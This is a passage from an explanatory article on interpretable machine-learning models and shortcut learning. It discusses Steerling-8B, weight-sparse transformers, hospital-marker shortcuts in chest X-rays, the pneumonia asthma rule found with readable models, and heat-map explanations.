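Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models that have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 over seven benchmarks, while the others ranged from 48.2 to 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. The other models were trained with two to sixteen times as much computing power, which may explain some of the 6-point difference. Guide Labs also says that its model is ahead of those trained with comparable resources. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the report, lists three models trained with about twice Steerling-8B's computing power, and one of them, LLaDA 8B, scored 61.8. LLaDA 8B is also the most similar to Steerling-8B in design, since both are trained to fill in blanks in a text.

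Steerling-8B beat the other two, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Its average over the other six benchmarks is 52.9, against 54.0 and 54.6. Its maths score was 14.0 before Guide Labs trained it further with more mathematical text, so the lead may reflect the choice of training data.

The gap is larger for the version that follows instructions, which averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five comparable models. None of the models compared is among the leading language models of 2026, so the results do not show how much a concept module would lower their scores. All of these figures for Steerling-8B are Guide Labs' own.

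### How much of Steerling-8B can people read?

Guide Labs reported in February that over 84% of the contribution to each token passed through the concept module, and the August report gives about 88%. Both figures include the discovered concepts, which have no names, so the share a person can read may be much smaller. For any one token, the model can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 discovered ones.

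Guide Labs wrote in February that dropping the residual, the unexplained channel, from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues tested a smaller model, leaving it out of training hurt performance enough that they kept it. A model can apparently learn to rely less on the residual, but it benefits from having one during training.

The exact sum also explains only the last step. An ordinary transformer computes whether "football" should be active, and people cannot read that computation. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model", and Madsen and colleagues limit their claim to specific questions about the output.

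A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. This cannot be quite right for the final step, because the named concepts are part of the sum that produces the output. Leakage is the more serious possibility. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to each word would be exact, but its name would still be misleading because it leaves out gender.

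To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during the main training, which leaves less opportunity for the scores to carry other information. They phased this out during the later round of training because correct labels are not available when people use the model. Their four measures of interpretability check whether the model detects the labelled concepts, how much its output depends on the module, whether named and discovered concepts overlap, and whether a concept favours words that suit its name. None of these would directly reveal whether "sports" carries information about gender, but a probe like the one used on the bird models could test for it.

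Madsen and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a concept to its hidden state. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After the main training, some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. Special training then taught the model to respond. In the final results, steering expressed concepts more strongly than naming them in the prompt had done in an earlier version of the model (1.25 against 0.91), but the text was of lower quality (1.06 against 1.59).

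### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI have also tried to make the inside of a transformer readable. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each neuron connects to many others, and its activity rarely matches anything a person could name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about 1 weight in 1,000, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

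The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. One task is to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. This part is called a circuit, and a circuit with fewer connections should be easier to understand.

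The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then closes the text with the matching mark. Gao and colleagues found that disabling a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task, which is good evidence that the model relies on it.

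When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights (Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many parameters). They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

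Reading the circuits is also slow. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and understood one only partly. They also started from a known task each time, whereas someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not know which behaviour to examine. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to read the quotation-mark circuit, whose parts have 41 connections in all, without knowing the task. They are more doubtful about the other two, whose parts have many more connections.

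*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead interprets one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models passed its tests, far more than in dense models. This approach might eventually let people search a model without choosing a task first, though explaining each weight is still far from explaining what thousands of them do together.

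Even so, one circuit let the researchers predict a fault before testing for it. At the end of a list, the model has to decide whether to close one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting them directly. In a long list, the other text should dilute this average, and the model should close only one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues found this error when they tried longer lists. Dense models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not read, made the same mistake on those lists.

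## Why do models learn shortcuts that tests miss?

Training minimises a loss that depends on whether a model's predictions match the labels, not on why they match. It therefore favours any feature that predicts the label in the collected data, whether that is a shadow on a lung or a mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. If the test data come from the same source, the mark predicts the label there too, so using it raises the model's test score.

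### A worked example

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis for 85% of patients at every hospital. A marker in the corner of the image gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients at this hospital, because one ward uses it and most pneumonia patients go to that ward. At the hospitals that later use the classifier, the marker appears at random, so it is right for only 50%.

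| Rule | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 85% | 85% |
| Marker only | 95% | 50% |
| Best combination of both | 95% | 50% |

The held-out test prefers the marker by 10 points, and in use the marker loses by 35.

A model that uses both cues is no more accurate than the marker alone if the cues make their mistakes independently. In that case, a cue that is right with probability p moves the log-odds by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the marker and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the shadow. When the cues disagree, the log-odds favor the marker's answer by 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of 77%. The model therefore chooses the marker's answer for every patient.

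The shadow does change the predicted risks, because the model is more confident when the shadow and the marker agree. This raises the held-out AUC from 0.95 for the marker alone to 0.98, which would have given someone comparing models by AUC even more reason to trust the combined model. In use, however, the combined model's AUC falls to about 0.68, while a model using only the shadow would have kept its AUC of 0.85.

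The marker determines the prediction only because it outweighs all the genuine evidence. If the X-rays contained a second genuine cue, also right 85% of the time and independent of the others, the two genuine cues would together add 3.47 and could outweigh the marker. The best combination would then be right for 96.5% of held-out patients and 85% in use. But genuine cues are rarely so independent. For example, two signs of the same infection will often both be faint in the same patient.

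More data from the same hospital would not help, since a million X-rays would only give a more precise estimate of the marker's 95%. Geirhos and colleagues write that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts a model could learn.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides the problem because the marker is wrong for so few patients. Worst-group accuracy makes it visible. To compute it, researchers divide the test cases by label and by suspected shortcut, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest figure. For 1,000 held-out patients in the example, the groups are:

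| Group | Patients | Marker rule | Shadow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 25 | 0% | 85% |
| No pneumonia, marker | 25 | 0% | 85% |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 475 | 100% | 85% |

The marker rule has 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, while the shadow rule has 85% for both. If only the sizes of the groups change when a rule is put to use, its overall accuracy cannot fall below its worst-group accuracy.

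Someone has to suspect the marker and record which X-rays have it before anyone can compute this. The groups that matter are also small. With 25 patients, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 7 points. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that having so few of these exceptions in the validation data (used to choose between models) made the choice unreliable.

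### Why easy features win

In the example, the model relies on the shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label better. A neural network may also rely on a shortcut that predicts the label less well, if the shortcut is easier to learn.

Models learn shortcuts partly because examples have less effect on training once the model predicts them well. With the usual classification loss, each example pushes the model's output in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. Once the network has learned an easy feature and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for most examples, the gap for each of them is only 0.01, so they have little further effect. Geirhos and colleagues write that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this to blocking in animals, where an animal that has learned that a flash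 of light means food may fail to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

Training examples that contradict the shortcut still have a strong effect on training, but a large network can memorise a few of them without learning the genuine cue. Delzer and Bender give this as one reason a handful of counterexamples in the training data does not prevent a shortcut.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easy it is to extract. They generated datasets with two hidden features, a "core" feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often than that. They mixed both features into 100 input numbers and multiplied the shortcut's contribution by up to 64, which made it more prominent but no more informative. They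 measured shortcut bias by comparing how much a trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

When the shortcut was prominent enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was right less often. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, an image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

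### The photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left. The tag appeared in both the training and the test pictures.

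The researchers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier. The neural network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The Fisher vector classifier summarised the edges and textures in each part of the picture as a long list of numbers and took a weighted sum of them. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction showed that the Fisher vector classifier often relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in a picture when the researchers edited out the tag, and it predicted "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

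Yet the two models' test scores for horses were almost the same. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45 and the network 81.60, where 100 means a perfect ranking, and the difference was not statistically significant. The network was clearly ahead for most other classes, so the tag may have hidden a real difference in how well the two models recognised horses.

The network also learned a shortcut. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Because the shortcut came from how the data was prepared, looking through the original photographs would not have revealed it.

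### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The best evidence that a shortcut can raise a test score comes from the study behind Geirhos and colleagues' pneumonia example. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

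A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Within each training hospital, where knowing the hospital does not help to rank patients, its AUC was 0.805 and 0.733. Zech and colleagues also ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines like this, which lack the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, because a high score shows how much of the benchmark a shortcut can solve.

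The network had also learned something about pneumonia. On the Indiana data, it scored higher than networks trained on only one of the hospitals, which scored 0.756 and 0.725, but these differences are uncertain because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed. The preprint, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, reports these AUCs:

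| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the held-out score accurately predicted performance in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. Each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.09, so the size of that fall is unclear, but the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores is statistically significant in all four datasets with unequal rates.

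Cropping out the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient would not have solved the problem. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital may not prevent the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network always correctly classified portable X-rays as coming from the emergency department or a ward. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

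Early detectors of COVID-19 had the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) concluded that then-recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that the way the training data was collected was nearly ideal for producing shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast alone could distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

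DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. The drain shows up on the X-ray, so a network can learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. Other hospitals use drains too, so the network may still score well there, but it could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

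### Waterbirds

In the X-ray studies, hospitals differed in many ways. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds benchmark in 2020, which isolates one shortcut, the background. They cut birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. In the test data, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so there were enough mismatched images to measure accuracy for every combination of bird and background.

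An ordinary network was about 97% accurate with the groups weighted as in the training data, but only about 60% accurate on its worst group. It had classified all the training photographs correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised some of the exceptions without learning to ignore the background. A network that used only the background would have scored 0% on its worst group, so this one also used the bird.

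### Shortcuts in language models

Text contains shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, a language model from 2018, appeared to have learned to judge arguments. But a model could do better than chance on the dataset of arguments by using only the word "not", and BERT's accuracy dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested BERT and the similar RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This correlation does not show that a model uses the word, so they had another language model remove suspicious patterns while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa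 on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, although both had trained on the same data. On reviews labelled as positive or negative, the method found no pattern that the models exploited.

BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than the leading language models of 2026, so these results cannot show how often the latest models use shortcuts. Learning from broader data first may help, as ImageNet apparently helped the network that ignored the copyright tag, but Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had not solved the problem for BERT. Developers also train current models on human preference data, which can contain spurious correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava found such correlations in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, but did not test whether any reward model relies on them.

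### Does a simpler model avoid shortcuts?

In the pneumonia example, a simpler model still relies on the marker. Logistic regression learns the weights that best combine the two cues, so its prediction follows the marker whenever the cues disagree. An optimal sparse tree leaves out the shadow, the genuine cue, because the tree is penalized for size. A tree that splits only on the marker has two leaves and misclassifies 5% of patients. Splitting on the shadow as well would add at least one leaf without correcting any mistakes.

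Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were "relatively unbiased", but that adding a single hidden layer biased the model towards the more available feature. They also proved a version of this result for simplified two-layer networks. A linear model may therefore be safer when a shortcut is prominent but predicts poorly. But "unbiased" here means that the model relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier for the training data would, and in the pneumonia example that classifier bases its prediction for every patient on the marker.

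A simple model can also depend more on a shortcut than a complex one does, if it cannot represent the genuine cue. In the earlier example of two drugs that work only as a pair, a linear model can make little use of the drug columns, so a ward marker may be its best feature. A network could learn the real pattern. In other cases, a model's structure rules out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell stars from moons, as their simpler network did, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image.

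The horse pictures also show that a model with a simple final step can take a shortcut that a deep network avoids. But the comparison isn't a fair test of simplicity, because only the deep network had first been trained on ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this training helped it recognise the animals themselves.

In *Fairness is Not Flat*, Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026) trained logistic regression and a neural network on tabular census data to predict who had a high income. Logistic regression gave a very large weight to capital gains, and adding large fake gains to low-income records changed the network's prediction every time. Both models therefore relied on the same column. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, since capital gains are a form of income and a very large gain is good evidence that somebody is rich.

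## What faults have interpretable models revealed?

A simple model can depend on a shortcut as heavily as a black box does. Its advantage, if it has one, comes from people reading it and finding the fault before anyone acts on its predictions. The best-known case comes from an American pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. Rich Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that he trained models for the project as a graduate student, and he and his colleagues described it in 2015.

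### A rule about asthma

The project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, and hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they were ahead by about 0.02.

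The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care and treated them successfully there. A hospital that relied on the rule could have sent asthmatic patients home.

The team decided that the neural networks were too risky for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight. They also knew several ways to correct the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma column, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network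 could have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy was protective.

### Had the neural networks learned the rule?

Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They report no test of this, although it would have been easy to change "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and check whether the network's predicted risk fell.

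The presumption is plausible because models reduce their loss by using patterns that hold in the data. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed the same source of pneumonia records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and report that the effect does not depend on the type of model. But equally accurate models can rely on different features, as the FICO credit models did, so the networks may have used asthma only weakly or only for some patients. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that effects like this "have been in all models", but no one has verified a claim that broad.

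The team's decision did not depend on the answer, because what they had learned about the data from reading the rules gave them a reason to distrust any model trained on it. A hospital could likewise use an interpretable model to look for problems in its records, even if it planned to use a black box for the predictions. The interpretable model would not reveal patterns that only the black box can represent, such as those involving many features at once.

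### What the later model showed

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained GAMs on one of the project's datasets. It had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and they held back 4,352 for testing. They also trained models on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
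| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the GAM with pair terms had an AUC 0.008 higher than that of the best black box. With only about 470 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the lead may be due to chance. The table also leaves out neural networks, which had caused the original concern. If they kept their earlier lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, their AUC would be about 0.86, level with the GAM.

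The GAM learned the asthma pattern again. Its curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

In Lengerich and colleagues' newer model, chest pain lowers the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, a history of asthma lowers the prediction to 8.9%, and a history of chest pain lowers it to less than 7.9%. If no pair term changes the result, a patient with all three conditions has a predicted risk of about 5%, half the average.

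So the original team had missed the largest of these three effects. Since the effect does not depend on the type of model, their logistic regression probably also had a negative weight on chest pain, which anyone inspecting the model could have seen.

### Missing measurements

Some curves reflected how people had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve showed high risk at very slow and very fast rates, and no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Instead, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. If a hospital entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 72, the prediction would rely on a part of the curve where the model had no data.

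The same code appeared in the results of a blood test for urea, which builds up when the kidneys fail. A value of 0 lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. The model was using the doctors' judgement as a clue, and this clue would disappear at a hospital that tested everyone.

Chang and colleagues found a related fault in intensive-care data. One column recorded how well patients' lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually skipped this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. This put a group of low-risk patients at 332, where the EBM's curve showed an anomaly. A patient with a measured value of 332 could therefore get a misleadingly low risk prediction. Smoother GAMs were much worse at showing the anomaly.

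### Right for an insurer, wrong for a hospital

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die with the care they usually receive, while a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how many would die without that care.

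Suppose 9% of asthmatics with pneumonia die after intensive care, and 25% would die at home. The insurer should use the 9% figure, and the hospital should use 25%. A held-out test compares predictions with the outcomes of patients who received intensive care, so a model that predicts 9% scores higher than one that predicts 25%. A model with a higher score can therefore be more misleading for the hospital.

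According to Lengerich and colleagues, the pneumonia data covers inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, so it includes nobody who was treated only at home. More records of the same kind would not fix this. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a similar example. If a hospital gives daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records cannot show how those patients would do without it.

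The 2015 paper attributes the asthmatics' low death rate to intensive care, while the journal's introduction to the interview adds that they sought help as soon as they noticed symptoms. If asthmatics arrived at an earlier stage of the illness, part of their lower risk was already present when they reached the hospital, and the model was partly right about them, but its asthma term would look the same even if intensive care were the only cause.

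### Jumps at round numbers

The pneumonia model's age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement at around 65, which could change how active people are, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the error bars are wider there and the jump may be due to chance. Caruana has since concluded that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy.

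Lengerich and colleagues searched for such effects systematically. A patient's untreated risk probably rises smoothly with a measurement such as creatinine, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. If doctors start an effective treatment at a fixed level, the observed death rate drops at that level, so patients just below it die more often than sicker patients just above it.

The researchers trained EBMs and ran two tests on each curve. In one, they replaced a sudden step with a sloping line and measured how much worse the model then fitted the outcomes. In the other, they looked for places where a rising curve turned downwards. In the pneumonia data, they found a jump in risk when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg, and a lower risk for patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney disease.

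They then used three collections of intensive-care records that together span three decades at one hospital. The latest collection has 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, risk rose when blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the latest collection, risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels.

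A hospital that used these curves to decide whom to treat first could put a patient with severely raised sodium behind one with a milder case. This is the same fault as with asthma, but it involves a measured quantity instead of a yes-or-no feature.

The latest records also list treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could check their explanation. Patients received more water and electrolytes when their sodium reached about 150, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This is better evidence than Caruana and colleagues had for chest pain, where they could only suggest a plausible reason.

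If treatment does cause these drops, the curves may also reveal a fault in medical practice, because some patients just below a threshold might benefit from the treatment. *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the creatinine pattern accounted for 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The main text of the 2025 version omits this figure and states that only prospective studies can establish the cause. Caution seems right, because many patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and already be on dialysis. Their survival would not show that dialysis helps a patient whose creatinine has just reached 4.

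In the oldest of the three collections of intensive-care records, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps became smoother in later records, but a jump at 80 appeared in all three collections.

### Can anyone read 4,456 terms?

Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on readmission data from 195,901 patients, and it matched boosted trees almost exactly (0.7833 against 0.7835). Reading all 4,456 of its terms at one minute each would take about 74 hours, and a minute would hardly be enough to work out why the heart-rate curve looked odd.

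The six-term lists for individual patients are much easier to read. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning to hospital, the top four terms were counts of previous hospital stays, and the patient had had 40. For another patient at similar risk, all six terms were drugs, which together suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

However, these lists are a poor way to find faults like the asthma rule. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, so it would appear at the bottom of a list that starts with the terms that raise risk most. To find such a fault, someone would have to look at the bottom of the list, preferably for patients whose predicted risk seems too low.

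Caruana and colleagues noticed some oddities in the curves they examined. Babies under two months had a lower predicted risk than older infants, which they explain partly by hospitals not sending at-risk newborns home. Having 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year also lowered the predicted risk. Many of these patients were having dialysis once or twice a week, so they were already receiving regular care.

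### An earthquake model

Similar faults occur outside medicine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes an EBM trained on 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. It has five features, so a person can look at all five curves and ten heat maps. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for a random forest and 0.92 for XGBoost, a larger gap than in either of the hospital studies.

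The EBM lowered the predicted risk of spreading where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater means more of the soil is wet enough to liquefy. The training data contained only 21 such sites, and the ground had spread at 2 of them. The model also lowered the predicted risk where shallow groundwater coincided with strong shaking, based on 35 sites with 2 cases of spreading.

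Hsiao and colleagues think something missing from the data, such as the type of soil, protected these places. If so, the model's predictions for them were right, but it would be wrong about a place with shallow groundwater and weaker soil. At one site 90 metres from a river, the test counted the EBM's prediction of no spreading as correct, even though the model made it mainly because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety.

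Unlike the pneumonia team, Hsiao and colleagues also examined the black boxes, using SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. In both the random forest and XGBoost, strong shaking often appeared to lower the risk, as it did in the EBM. This supports the presumption that black boxes learn the same faults as readable models trained on the same data.

People can find some of these faults without a readable model. The same group had reported the reversed effect of shaking in an XGBoost model in 2024. With the EBM, they could also see exactly which range of values was affected, count the sites behind it and change the curve.

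### What the reader has to know

A curve shows how a feature changes the prediction, but readers need to know how the feature should change it to recognize a fault. In the earthquake model, the most important term was the heat map for elevation and shaking. Hsiao and colleagues could read this term as easily as the one for groundwater, but they did not correct it because they did not know what it should look like. Elevation has no clear physical link to spreading and may stand in for soil type or distance to a river.

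The automated tests that Lengerich and colleagues ran can find a jump in a risk curve without any medical knowledge. But the researchers needed medical knowledge to choose what to search for and to explain the peaks that the tests found. They searched only for peaks and ignored valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

Caruana writes that his group finds problems of this kind every time it applies a readable model to a new dataset. He is summarizing his experience with many datasets, not reporting a systematic count. People who expect problems may also find explanations for bumps in a model's curves that are only noise. Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that even a real bump could come from a correlated feature, and that adding or removing features would change the curves.

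Some faults do not appear in the curves. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, trained an EBM to find overshooting tops in satellite images. These are domes of cloud that rise above the flat top of a storm and often accompany severe weather. Labelling the domes by hand would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers used labels from radar data that marked convection, the rising air that produces storms. They compared the curves with the way experts recognise the domes and made small changes, but a curve could fit the radar labels perfectly without showing that they marked something slightly different from the domes.

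A fault can also go unnoticed because the curve looks right. Suppose that heart failure triples an untreated pneumonia patient's odds of dying, but with good care it raises them only 1.5 times. A model trained on patients who received that care learns the lower figure. A doctor who reads it has no reason to question the term, because it shows heart failure raising the risk as expected, but it understates the danger of sending the patient home. The asthma term attracted attention because treatment had reversed the effect, making asthma appear to lower the risk.

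## Can explanations of a black box find shortcuts?

In the earthquake study, SHAP showed that two black boxes had learned the same reversed effect of shaking as the EBM. Defenders of black boxes can take this as evidence that a model doesn't have to be readable, as long as people can inspect it afterwards with good tools.

But the task was easy for SHAP there, because the model had only five features and each had a name. For a photograph, a similar method gives one number per pixel. A person then has to work out what those pixels show and whether the model should be using them.

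### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel by its contribution to the model's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

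R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the amount that neuron i added to neuron j's input. Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 4, with 3 from neuron A and 1 from neuron B. If A got two thirds of its input from the first pixel and one third from the second, it passes 2 back to the first pixel and 1 to the second. If B got all its input from the second pixel, it passes 1 back to that pixel. Each pixel then has a relevance of 2, and the total is still 4.

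Relevance can also be negative. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in watermarked photographs, where the watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the heat map showed the mouth counting towards "not smiling" and the watermark counting against it.

A heat map can expose a shortcut like this only if the picture contains it. About four fifths of the horse pictures in the earlier example had no copyright tag, so someone who checked three of them at random would have had about an even chance of seeing no tag.

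### Sorting heat maps with SpRAy

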